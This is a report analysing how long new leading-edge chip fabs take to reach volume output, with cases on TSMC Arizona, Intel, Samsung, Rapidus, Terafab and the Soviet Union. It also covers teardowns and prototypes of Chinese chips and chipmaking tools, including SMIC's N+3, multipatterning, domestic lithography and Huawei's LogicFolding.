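Later fabs on the site have not been much quicker from announcement to output. TSMC announced the second, for 3 nm chips, in December 2022. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that tools would start to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to 张, Wei said on TSMC's October call that volume production would move forward to the third quarter of 2027, less than a year after the first tools arrive. The second fab's longer wait was partly TSMC's choice, because the company timed the fab to demand.

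TSMC publishes no cost per wafer for Arizona, but its margins allow a rough estimate of the extra cost. TSMC (2025) told investors that its gross margin for the second quarter of 2025 had fallen by slightly more than one percentage point, mainly because of Arizona. On revenue of about $30 billion, one point is $300 million. For a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a quarter, that is around $5,000 per wafer. The extra cost was probably higher because the fab was not yet running at full capacity, but some of it should disappear as output grows and start-up costs fall.

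Customers pay part of the extra cost of making chips in Arizona. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips made there cost her company between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan.

TSMC expects its overseas fabs, which include plants in Japan and Germany, to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the next few years and by three to four points later. The Arizona subsidiary's profit has been erratic. Taiwan News reported that it fell 99% in a single quarter of 2025, to $1.3 million, as the costs of the second fab mounted. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 even with the overseas fabs included.

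For compute governance, TSMC's Arizona project adds factories but no independent supplier. Once the announced fabs are finished, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in the United States, which strengthens the US government's control over the industry.

### GlobalFoundries, Intel and Samsung

GlobalFoundries gave up developing leading-edge processes despite having a rich owner. AMD sold its fabs in 2008 to the government of Abu Dhabi, which turned them into a foundry. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip business. When GlobalFoundries' own 14 nm process ran into trouble, it licensed Samsung's in 2014 and was making AMD's chips with it about two years later. It then developed a 7 nm process and began installing EUV machines at its plant in New York State.

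GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in August 2018, before any volume production. Management argued that too few customers wanted 7 nm chips to repay the investment, and that the money would earn more in specialized chips for products such as cars and radios. AMD moved its 7 nm orders to TSMC, and IBM turned to Samsung for its next server processors. GlobalFoundries' most advanced process is still 12 nm.

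GlobalFoundries' decision was commercial, so it does not prove that the 7 nm process would have failed. It is better evidence about the size of the market. By 2018, GlobalFoundries was one of four companies still pursuing 7 nm, and it no longer expected to find enough customers.

Intel had technical delays with its 10 nm process, but its trouble also had a similar source, which American Affairs identifies as falling volume. Intel once sold 300 million to 400 million processors a year and needed several fabs to make them. By 2023 it sold perhaps 190 million to 230 million. TSMC calls a fab with 10,000 wafer starts a month small and one with more than 100,000 a "giga-fab", and says running costs are high in small fabs and low in giga-fabs. American Affairs calculates that one giga-fab could make about 262 million processors a year, more than Intel could sell.

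Large fabs have an advantage partly because they need proportionally fewer spare machines. EUV machines need regular repair, and a fab without a spare loses output whenever one stops. Keeping two spares for 20 running machines adds 10% to the number a fab must buy, while keeping one spare for three running machines adds a third. American Affairs puts the price of a leading-edge giga-fab at $20 billion to $30 billion, which looks far too low, since five 20,000-wafer modules would cost about $150 billion.

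Intel has tried twice to fill its fabs with other companies' chips. It opened a foundry service in 2013 and closed it in 2018, after a few customers had placed small orders at high cost. The second attempt began in 2021. Designers hesitated because Intel also sells its own chips, and they feared it would serve its own products first and learn their plans from their orders. Meanwhile, Intel was sending its most advanced designs to TSMC. The share of silicon in its products made in outside factories rose from 20–25% in June 2023 to roughly 30% in April 2024.

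In Intel's second attempt, its foundry division reported operating losses of $7 billion in 2023, about $13 billion in 2024 and about $10 billion in 2025. The total, about $30 billion, is the price of a new 2 nm module. The money did produce Intel's 18A process, which roughly competes with TSMC's 2 nm. 18A went into volume production in Arizona in late 2025, a little over four years after Intel put it on its public roadmap. Most of the output goes into Intel's own processors.

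By then the US government had taken a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel had also warned that it might abandon 18A's successor, 14A, if no large outside customer appeared. In 2026 Terafab, the chip venture of SpaceX and Tesla, became that customer, and it is paying to license the process. 史 (2026), in *马斯克的Terafab被传"进度赶不上雄心" 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*, reports that Intel expects to start its own trial production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and, if that goes well, volume production in 2028.

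Samsung still competes with TSMC at the leading edge but has not caught up. It began 3 nm production in June 2022, half a year before TSMC, with a new transistor design that TSMC adopted only at 2 nm. Being first brought Samsung little benefit, because its early yields were reportedly poor and large customers stayed away. In 2025, Nvidia and Qualcomm were reportedly considering Samsung for some 2 nm chips despite yield problems that year, mainly to avoid depending on a single supplier.

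Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, also lacked customers. Samsung announced it in November 2021 and meant to open it in 2024, then enlarged the plan, switched it to 2 nm and moved the opening to 2026. It had little reason to install tools before it had orders. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from the plant over several years. On the revised schedule, the plant would take about five years from announcement to opening, even though Samsung has made chips in Texas since the 1990s.

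### Rapidus and the value of a license

Japan's Rapidus is attempting a bigger jump than any of these companies. Eight large Japanese firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in August 2022, when the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were at about 40 nm. Rapidus plans to skip every generation in between and go straight to 2 nm. The founders put in only ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million). Nearly all the money comes from the Japanese government, which had promised around ¥1.7 trillion ($12 billion) by 2025. Rapidus has estimated that it needs about ¥5 trillion to reach volume production.

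Rapidus gets its know-how from IBM, which no longer makes chips but runs a research line in Albany, New York. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers there to learn IBM's 2 nm design. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed working transistors in July. Rapidus has long promised volume production in 2027, though Tom's Hardware describes that year's planned production as a trial. If the company meets its date, it will have reached volume production five years after its founding.

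Making working transistors is an early step in developing a chip process. Tom's Hardware divides this development into stages and argues that a company can license only the first, the transistor design. Engineers then have to build hundreds of interdependent steps around the transistor, each with hundreds or even thousands of adjustable settings. After that, they have to fit the steps together so that heat from one does not ruin the results of another, write the design rules that customers need, and move the process to a production fab.

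A license is most useful when the licensor has already solved the production problems. GlobalFoundries licensed the whole of Samsung's 14 nm process and used it successfully, so the claim about licensing is too strong as a general rule. Samsung was bringing that process into production in its own fabs and could pass on the recipes and the corrections to them. IBM, Rapidus's licensor, has no high-volume fab, so Rapidus has to learn for itself how to get good yields from thousands of wafers.

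### Terafab

In March 2026, Elon Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of his companies SpaceX and Tesla to make and package processors and memory on one site in Texas. Terafab would not be a foundry in the usual sense, because its chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and SpaceX's planned data centers in orbit rather than to outside customers. Tom's Hardware notes that the foundries of recent decades were spin-offs from established chipmakers, had government backing or served niche markets. Terafab's founders have never run a chip fab, but they have a great deal of money and can guarantee their own orders.

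So far they have committed to a first phase of $16.8 billion, with a state grant of $30 million, according to *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The larger figure of up to $119 billion comes from SpaceX's *Project Description*, part of its application for a tax reduction. It covers up to four phases, and SpaceX will decide on each one only after building the previous one. *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla* (Prior, 2026) adds that SpaceX and Tesla have not settled who will pay for what.

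HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process, while Musk's own team builds and runs the plant. Intel's staff are helping to choose the tools. Terafab also approached TSMC, which is willing to discuss using capacity at the site but insists on running any plant it takes part in. 史 reports that Musk would probably refuse that condition.

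Terafab has reportedly begun ordering tools from the usual suppliers, including ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. SpaceX told Texas officials that the project would create a "domestically controlled semiconductor ecosystem" and reduce reliance on foreign supply chains. It may do so for finished chips, but the plant will still depend on the Netherlands and Japan for tools, as TSMC does.

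People with the right experience are scarce, and Terafab is hiring them from its rivals. *Tesla taps Intel 18A veteran to lead Terafab chip project in Texas* (Li, 2026) reports that its director, Gary Jiang, spent nearly 18 years in manufacturing at Intel. Many of the team came from TSMC's and Intel's American operations. The team had grown to about 300 by December 2026, compared with around 3,000 employees at TSMC's first Arizona fab. Terafab recruits mostly through Tesla because SpaceX is a defense contractor and can sometimes hire only US citizens and permanent residents.

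Musk aims to produce a first test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the third quarter of 2028, about two and a half years after the announcement. He told investors that he put "big error bars" on this schedule, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). He also said ASML and other toolmakers were speeding up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Six weeks later the test line in Austin was not ready to receive its ASML machine, and delivery slipped from December 2026 to early 2027. An October report had already put the arrival of the first EUV machine in mid-2027. Tesla has since talked to Intel about making its chips in Intel's own fabs if Terafab falls further behind.

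Terafab's schedule depends on copying 14A, a process that Intel has not finished, and this is a more serious problem than a late building. TSMC's Arizona plant, by contrast, copied a process that TSMC had run for years. Terafab's first test chip is due before Intel expects to begin its own trial production. That date is not impossible, because a test chip can use only part of the process. But for volume production in 2028, Intel would have to complete 14A on time and Terafab would have to reproduce it almost immediately.

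Chip engineers and industry writers doubt several other things about the project:

- *Scale.* Musk's long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power. Using estimates by the analysis firm Bernstein, Tom's Hardware calculated that this would take about 25 million wafers a year for the processors alone, or 105 modules at a cost of more than $3 trillion. With 100 lithography machines in each module, Terafab would need 10,500. ASML shipped 179 of the relevant types in 2025, so the order would take it almost 60 years.
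- *Process skill.* Electrek points out that Tesla had experience of designing chips but had never employed the specialists in lithography, etching and yield who run a fab.
- *Design time.* A writer at SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, argues that designing a complex AI chip for a new process takes longer than building the fab, so more factories would not quickly relieve a shortage.

The objection about scale is decisive against the terawatt but weak against the first phase. At $30 billion for 20,000 wafer starts a month, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 11,000, and fewer if some of the money goes to memory and packaging. By Bernstein's conversion, 11,000 a month would still produce enough processors each year to draw about 5 gigawatts. Manufacturing Dive puts the world's current supply at about 20 gigawatts. Even a small leading-edge fab with good yields would therefore matter to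 anyone trying to count or limit AI chips, if it could also get the memory.

Terafab's team told ASML in the summer of 2026 that they might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030, roughly what one large module needs. ASML has not yet included most of this demand in its production forecasts, because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious.

### The Soviet Union under CoCom

All these companies could buy their tools on the open market, but the Soviet Union could not. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on strategic exports to communist countries through a body called CoCom, whose lists included advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

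The Soviet government had ambition and scientists, and in the early 1960s it built a whole city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, outside Moscow. The historian Chris Miller recounts in *Chip War* (2022) that Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the industry, gave his engineers an American chip and ordered them to copy it exactly. Copying became the general method. Spies and front companies supplied Western chips, documents and, increasingly, chipmaking machines. IBM announced the System/360, the leading mainframe computer, in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's first copies of it appeared around 1972.

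According to Miller, the industry could make close copies of Intel's chips in the 1980s but stayed about five years behind. An industry that copies chips has to wait for the original to go on sale, obtain it, work out its structure and learn to manufacture it, and by then the leader has a newer one. If the number of transistors on the best chips doubles every two years, chips that are five years behind have less than a fifth as many transistors as the leader's.

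A finished chip reveals the layout of its circuits but very little about how it was made. It contains no record of the temperatures, gases and cleaning steps that produced it, or of the thousands of failed wafers that taught engineers to avoid defects. Soviet factories had to work out the process using impure materials and smuggled machines they could not order spare parts for. They also had less chance to learn from production, because their main customer was the military, while American and Japanese firms were making chips by the million for calculators, computers and televisions.

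In 1988, East German engineers presented a one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a few years after Japanese companies had begun selling such chips in volume. East Germany spent billions on microelectronics but never mass-produced the chip.

The embargo was one of several causes of this failure. Central planning discouraged factories from taking risks, there was hardly any consumer market, and Moscow itself chose to copy. Some restricted technology also got through CoCom's controls. The case therefore cannot show how China would do under an embargo, since China has a large electronics industry, strong civilian demand and fabs already full of Western machines.

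Whether the controls worked also depends on their aim. They did not stop the Soviet Union from making chips good enough to guide missiles, but they probably helped preserve the West's lead, which had grown large in computing by the 1980s.

### How much the cases can prove

These seven cases are a small sample, and their backers had different goals. GlobalFoundries wanted a profit, while Japan wants a domestic supplier and is prepared to lose money for years. TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona followed a January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, so its size reflects politics as well as costs. The dates are also a poor guide to how fast a company could have built a fab, because it may have delayed construction for lack of orders, as Samsung did.

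With those reservations, four to five years is a reasonable minimum for leading-edge production at a new site or on a new process, even when the builder can buy every tool. GlobalFoundries needed only about two years for 14 nm, but it had an existing fab and a licensor with a process close to production. Terafab's schedule is much shorter than usual. A country that has to develop its own lithography machines must do that work as well, though it can do some of it while building the fab.

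No company in the modern cases tried to build a separate supply chain, so these cases offer no direct evidence on whether one is possible. The companies' plants all remain within reach of the toolmakers' governments. A successful entrant does, however, add to the number of parties whose cooperation a regime needs. If Rapidus succeeds, a register of AI chips will need production figures from a Japanese company, and limits on sales will need Tokyo's agreement. Terafab would add a producer that uses its own chips, so a regulator would have no sale to an outside customer to record.

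| Case | Money | From decision to volume output | Source of know-how | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | $12 billion planned in 2020, $265 billion in 2026 | About 4.5 years | Its own fabs and staff in Taiwan | 4 nm in volume, 3 nm due in 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries, 7 nm | Company judged the further cost too high | Never reached | Its own research, after a Samsung license for 14 nm | Stopped in 2018, still at 12 nm |
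| Intel, 18A | About $30 billion of foundry losses, 2023–2025 | A little over 4 years | Its own research | In volume, mostly for Intel's own chips |
| Samsung, Taylor | $17 billion at first, later more | About 5 years on the revised plan | Its own fabs in South Korea | Large Tesla order, 5.9% of the foundry market |
| Rapidus | About ¥5 trillion needed, mostly public | 5 years planned | IBM's 2 nm research | Pilot line, production planned for 2027 |
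| Terafab | $16.8 billion committed, up to $119 billion | 2.5 years planned | Intel's 14A license and hired engineers | Test line late, Intel considered as backup |
| Soviet Union | Large state program, no reliable total | About 8 years to copy the IBM System/360 | Copied chips and smuggled tools | Stayed about 5 years behind in the 1980s |

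## Teardowns and prototypes of Chinese chips and tools

China is trying to build a separate supply chain, and outsiders can examine some of the results. Its foundries do not publish their yields, but anyone can buy a Chinese phone and cut its processor open. Chinese chipmaking machines are much harder to examine, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources and the makers' own claims.

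### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023. Analysts who took the phone apart found a processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made with N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. The United States had tried since 2020 to keep SMIC from making anything finer than 10 nm, and its rules of October 2022 were meant to push Chinese fabs back behind 14 nm. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that SMIC had advanced despite the controls.

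The advance was less sudden than it seemed. TSMC had made 7 nm chips in volume without EUV by 2018, and SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. Mining chips are easier to make because they lack the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor. SMIC had also been working on N+2 since at least early 2020. What was new was that SMIC could make a complex chip in the quantities needed for a commercial phone. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with such chips in 2023.

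The phone still relied on foreign suppliers. Its memory came from SK hynix, which said it no longer did business with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei had obtained the chips. Industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. CSIS also thought Huawei had very likely used American design software, probably pirated.

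### What a teardown can measure

To examine a processor, a laboratory strips off the packaging, photographs the circuit and cuts slices thin enough for an electron microscope. Engineers then measure the transistors and wires and compare them with those of known processes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which covers a later Huawei chip, also reconstructs the full set of photomasks. If the chip comes from a phone sold to the public, these measurements prove that the process exists and works.

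Teardowns reveal almost nothing about yield or production cost. SMIC discards its faulty chips, and a good chip from a line with a 20% yield looks the same as one from a line with an 80% yield. Phone sales give a minimum for the number of working chips, but don't show how many wafers SMIC used to make them.

Foreign memory chips inside a package are easy to spot because they carry their makers' markings, but foreign tools are harder to identify because they leave no such markings on the wafer. Even the type of lithography can be uncertain. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, could distinguish layers that needed two rounds of patterning from layers that needed four, but they did not try to infer from their slices which wavelength had printed a layer.

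### The Kirin 9030 and SMIC's N+3 process

Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor appeared in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology, and found it well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis published more detailed measurements in June 2026. They compared the Kirin with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm technology that uses EUV for some layers.

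Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that sit in rows of fixed height. Two lengths largely determine how many transistors fit on a chip: the height of the row, and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Ahmad and Wagner calculated density for a typical mix of simple and complex cells. All their figures for SMIC and for N6 fit one relation:

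transistors per unit of area ≈ 1.47 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The figure of 1.47 is the average number of transistors in a slot one gate pitch wide and one cell high. A slot can hold two, but cells need some empty space between them.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | 93 (from the relation above) |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
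| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+4, theoretical | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5, theoretical | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

SMIC's N+3 has the same gate pitch as TSMC's N6 and is 5% denser because its cells are 5% shorter. This makes it a real advance on N+2, but TSMC has since moved ahead by several generations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors, fits about 224 million transistors per mm². N+3 is half as dense, so SMIC needs twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors.

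Ahmad and Wagner also found that the finest wires in the Kirin have a pitch of 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors. They called this comparison cherry-picked. Those wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel's 18A process is much denser overall because it supplies power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front.

The Kirin is further behind in energy efficiency than in density. In one set of tests, Apple's low-power core did 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. The test doesn't show how much of this gap comes from Apple's better process and how much from its better core designs. Apple's M1 from 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is closer in technology, but its fastest core was still 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same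 power. A data center with less efficient chips needs more electricity and cooling for each unit of compute.

The Kirin phones showed progress toward using Chinese memory, but some still used foreign memory. The 12 GB version had Samsung memory of a type that entered volume production in 2022, so it was not very old stock. Some 16 GB versions had memory from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, packaged in November 2025. Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, relied on foreign suppliers for more important parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK hynix.

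According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to its Chinese rival Hua Hong because the government told it to. GlobalFoundries' success with Samsung's 14 nm process suggests that such a license can work well when the licensor already makes chips in volume. The license would give foreign governments more fabs to track and make sanctions aimed only at SMIC less effective.

### How multipatterning works

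Chipmakers describe a row of parallel lines by its pitch, the width of one line plus the gap next to it. The 36 nm limit for immersion DUV applies to each line and each gap, so the tightest pitch in a single exposure is 72 nm, or nearer 80 nm in ordinary production. The Kirin 9030 contains fins, upright strips of silicon that form its transistors, at a pitch of 32 nm. SMIC reaches that pitch by using the lithography machine for a coarse pattern and dividing it with films. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed the starting pitch as 128 nm:

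1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, called mandrels, 128 nm apart.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all flat surfaces. The film survives only on the sides of the ridges, as a thin wall on each side.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two walls remain where each ridge stood, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
5. The fab uses these walls to carve a new set of ridges in the layer below, then repeats steps 2 to 4. The pitch falls to 32 nm.
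6. The lithography machine prints one or more further patterns to cut the long lines into pieces and remove the ones the circuit does not need.
7. A final etch carves the result into the silicon.

One round of films is called self-aligned double patterning, and two rounds are called quadruple patterning. The Kirin's finest wires also appear to need quadruple patterning, while double patterning is enough for the next two layers of wires, at 38 nm and 40 nm. Higher up, the wires are about 80 nm apart or more, and a single exposure is enough. None of the wires in TSMC's N6 need quadruple patterning.

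The films work well for regular rows of lines. For irregular patterns, such as the holes that connect one layer of wires to the next, a fab has to split the pattern across several photomasks and expose them one after another.

SMIC needed more than fine lines to reach N6's density. It also cut the fins in each transistor to two, placed the electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to one side as in N6, and narrowed the insulating gaps between cells. Each of these changes saves area but gives designers less freedom or makes the chip harder to manufacture.

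### What multipatterning costs

An EUV machine could print many of these patterns in one exposure. With DUV, the fab needs one exposure for the ridges and at least one for the cuts, with several deposition and etching steps in between. If a layer needs four exposures, a lithography machine that can expose 200 wafers an hour finishes that layer on only 50 wafers an hour, so the fab must buy more machines or make fewer chips. It also needs more deposition and etching tools, an area where Chinese toolmakers have made more progress than in lithography.

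Alignment errors are harder to fix with money. The films prevent some of them, because the ridge beside each wall sets its position, rather than a second exposure. But the spacing now depends on the thickness of the film. If the film is 1 nm too thick, the gap between the walls of neighboring ridges shrinks by 2 nm while the gap left by each ridge stays the same, so wide and narrow gaps alternate. Ahmad and Wagner saw widths alternating between 21.5 nm and 24 nm in the Kirin's finest wires and took this as a sign of quadruple patterning.

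The cuts still depend on how accurately the machine aligns each exposure. If two exposures each have a typical error of 2 nm relative to the wafer, and the errors are independent, their typical error relative to each other is √2 times as large, or 2.8 nm. In a pattern with a pitch of 32 nm, a cut that is 8 nm off may miss its line or damage the next one. An error of that size should be rare, but a chip has billions of features and many such layers.

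The extra steps also add to the small losses that build up over thousands of steps, but teardowns can't show how many chips SMIC loses. In an interview for *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), the economist Samirul Ariff Othman said he expected immersion DUV, in general, to lead to more alignment errors and defects than EUV, and to lower yields.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted N+3 as a production process for phone chips but argued that yields on much larger AI chips would be too low for it to be viable. Huawei's Ascend 950, whose dies SMIC makes on N+3, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, had two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since the 950 depends more on SMIC than the 910C did. At the example defect density used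 earlier, the yield would be 35% for the smaller dies and 18% for the larger ones. TechInsights may be right that a company could not make money this way, but the Ascend 950 went into mass production in early 2026.

SMIC still has ways to raise density without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner's theoretical N+4 would match TSMC's 5 nm process, but two more layers of wires might need quadruple patterning. Their N+5 would move the power supply to the back of the chip and come close to the high-performance version of Intel's 18A. They consider each change plausible on its own but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3.

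### Domestic DUV machines

SMIC makes these chips mostly with imported machines, so its independence depends more on where its lithography tools come from than on another gain in density. Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known company, began producing immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to a source quoted in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, a 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Two state-owned shareholders founded the company in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established maker of lithography machines, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose prototype SMIC had been testing since 2025.

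Aishengna plans to make about five lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The Chinese machine can print chips of the 28 nm generation in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. It is less reliable than ASML's and contains some critical parts from Japan.

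Even 25 machines could matter if they worked well. A machine that exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time would make about 50,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm-class wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, one such machine could support 1,000 wafer starts a month, and 25 could support 25,000. Useful output would fall by about half if the machines ran only 35% of the time, or if half the wafers needed reworking because of misalignment. JP Morgan's analysts likewise responded to the announcement by distinguishing a handful of tools from tools that can run thousands of wafers with good yield, alignment, speed and reliability.

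Qualifying a new machine on a production line can take months, and Reuters' source said that Aishengna's needed more testing. The announcement therefore does not refute forecasts that put commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews suggested, though it makes them look less reliable. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for the first viable domestic scanner (a complete lithography machine) capable of 7 nm. The gap between that date and the deliveries planned for 2026 depends largely on what counts as viable.

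A domestic scanner also needs consumables. James reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use. A fab that replaced every ASML machine with a Chinese one would still have to import photoresist or find a domestic substitute that performs as well.

SMEE claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are domestic and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A count of components is a poor measure of independence, because the rest may include a lens material or sensor that has no substitute.

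### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

China's EUV project is further from production. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the engineers worked under aliases, and China had recruited foreign-trained specialists since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

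No independent laboratory has been able to examine the machine, so this evidence is weaker than a teardown. It is still stronger evidence than a company's announcement, because the project was secret and its members had no obvious reason to advertise it.

In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex, founded two years earlier, publicly showed an EUV light source. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, it produces more than 15 watts, and 90% of its components are domestic. The company expects to take three to five years to commercialize it. Like ASML's source, it makes EUV light from a laser-heated plasma, a gas of charged particles. ASML creates the plasma by firing powerful laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin in a vacuum chamber (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

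ASML's most powerful industrial source produces 600 watts, 40 times as much, and the company has demonstrated 1,000 watts. Power determines speed, because each spot on the wafer needs a certain dose of light. ASML's first production source delivered about 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power*. TrendForce (2026) puts current output at about 220 wafers an hour with 600 watts. If the time for each wafer consists of a fixed part for handling and a part that shrinks as power rises, these two points give

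seconds per wafer ≈ 7.5 + 5,330 / power in watts

At 15 watts, the machine processes about ten wafers an hour. This figure is rough because the two ASML machines also differ in other ways, and it assumes that a Chinese scanner would match ASML's in everything except the light source.

If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers and the machine runs half the time, one scanner could complete about 180 wafers a month. That might be enough for a small military program, but it would not be enough for a country that wanted millions of AI processors.

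But China does not have that scanner, and the source is only one part of it. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the whole light path must be in a vacuum and the machine must use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, 2% of the light remains (0.7¹¹), so 15 watts at the source become 0.3 watts at the wafer. With mirrors that reflect 65%, the wafer would get less than half as much. The scanner also has to move the photomask and the wafer at high speed, in step with each other, and place each pattern to within a few nanometers.

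A complete scanner must then run for months at a steady power, despite tin debris that can damage its mirrors, and print layers that line up with those from other machines. The fab also needs suitable photoresist, nearly flawless reflective masks and tools to inspect them. This stage can take years, as it did for ASML. The industry had planned to introduce EUV around 2010 but did so almost a decade later, and according to Bits&Chips the weak light source was by far the main reason. Chinese engineers know that the design works, and some of them helped to build it, but they lack the network of suppliers that makes ASML's mirrors and lasers.

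South Korean experts were skeptical of the October demonstration. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports doubts that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggested that China might publicize prototypes to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine several years earlier, but he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives are good reasons to discount claims about timing, but weaker reasons to doubt the reported 15 watts, which is too modest a figure to impress ASML.

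### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to increase density without finer lithography, using a method it calls LogicFolding. Its engineers split a block of logic between two dies, which a factory then bonds face to face. This process, called hybrid bonding, joins copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other, without solder. The pads can be so small and numerous that the joint works almost like another layer of wires.

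Folding doubles the number of transistors that can fit above a given area of the package. It also shortens wires, because a signal that used to cross the chip can take a short vertical path to the other die. Shorter wires carry signals faster and need fewer power-consuming amplifiers.

Huawei reports that its 2026 phone processor, which folds part of the logic into two layers, has 54% higher density, 41% lower power consumption and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The power reduction would matter most, given how far the Kirin 9030 lagged in efficiency. All three figures are Huawei's own, and a teardown could directly check only the density.

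Huawei's density figures also aren't directly comparable with other estimates, because Huawei counts transistors in both layers against the area of one. Its starting figure for 2025 is 155 million transistors per mm², while Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million for that year's process. Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million, which it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert this to 295 million on their own scale. When they count stacked layers in an AMD processor due in 2026 as Huawei does, they get 460 million. Huawei's stacked chip would have the density of a much newer process, but its transistors would still be 5 nm- to 7 nm-class and use more power than that process's transistors.

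Large AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips, because a stack works only if both dies work, and larger dies have lower yields. Epoch AI illustrates this with the yields used earlier, 70% for a phone die and 12% for an 800 mm² AI die. At those yields, both dies are good in 49% of phone stacks but only about 1.4% of AI stacks, before any bonding losses.

Those figures apply if the factory bonds whole wafers together without sorting the dies. It could instead test the dies first and bond only the good ones. This would avoid losing good dies that are bonded to bad ones, but placing dies one at a time is slower. Smaller dies would also help. At 400 mm² and a 35% yield, about 12% of unsorted stacks would work.

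Sorting does not solve the problem of heat. An AI processor draws hundreds of watts, compared with around 10 for a phone processor. In a stack, one die sits between the other and the cooling system, and power has to reach both. Larger dies also warp more, which makes it harder to align millions of copper pads.

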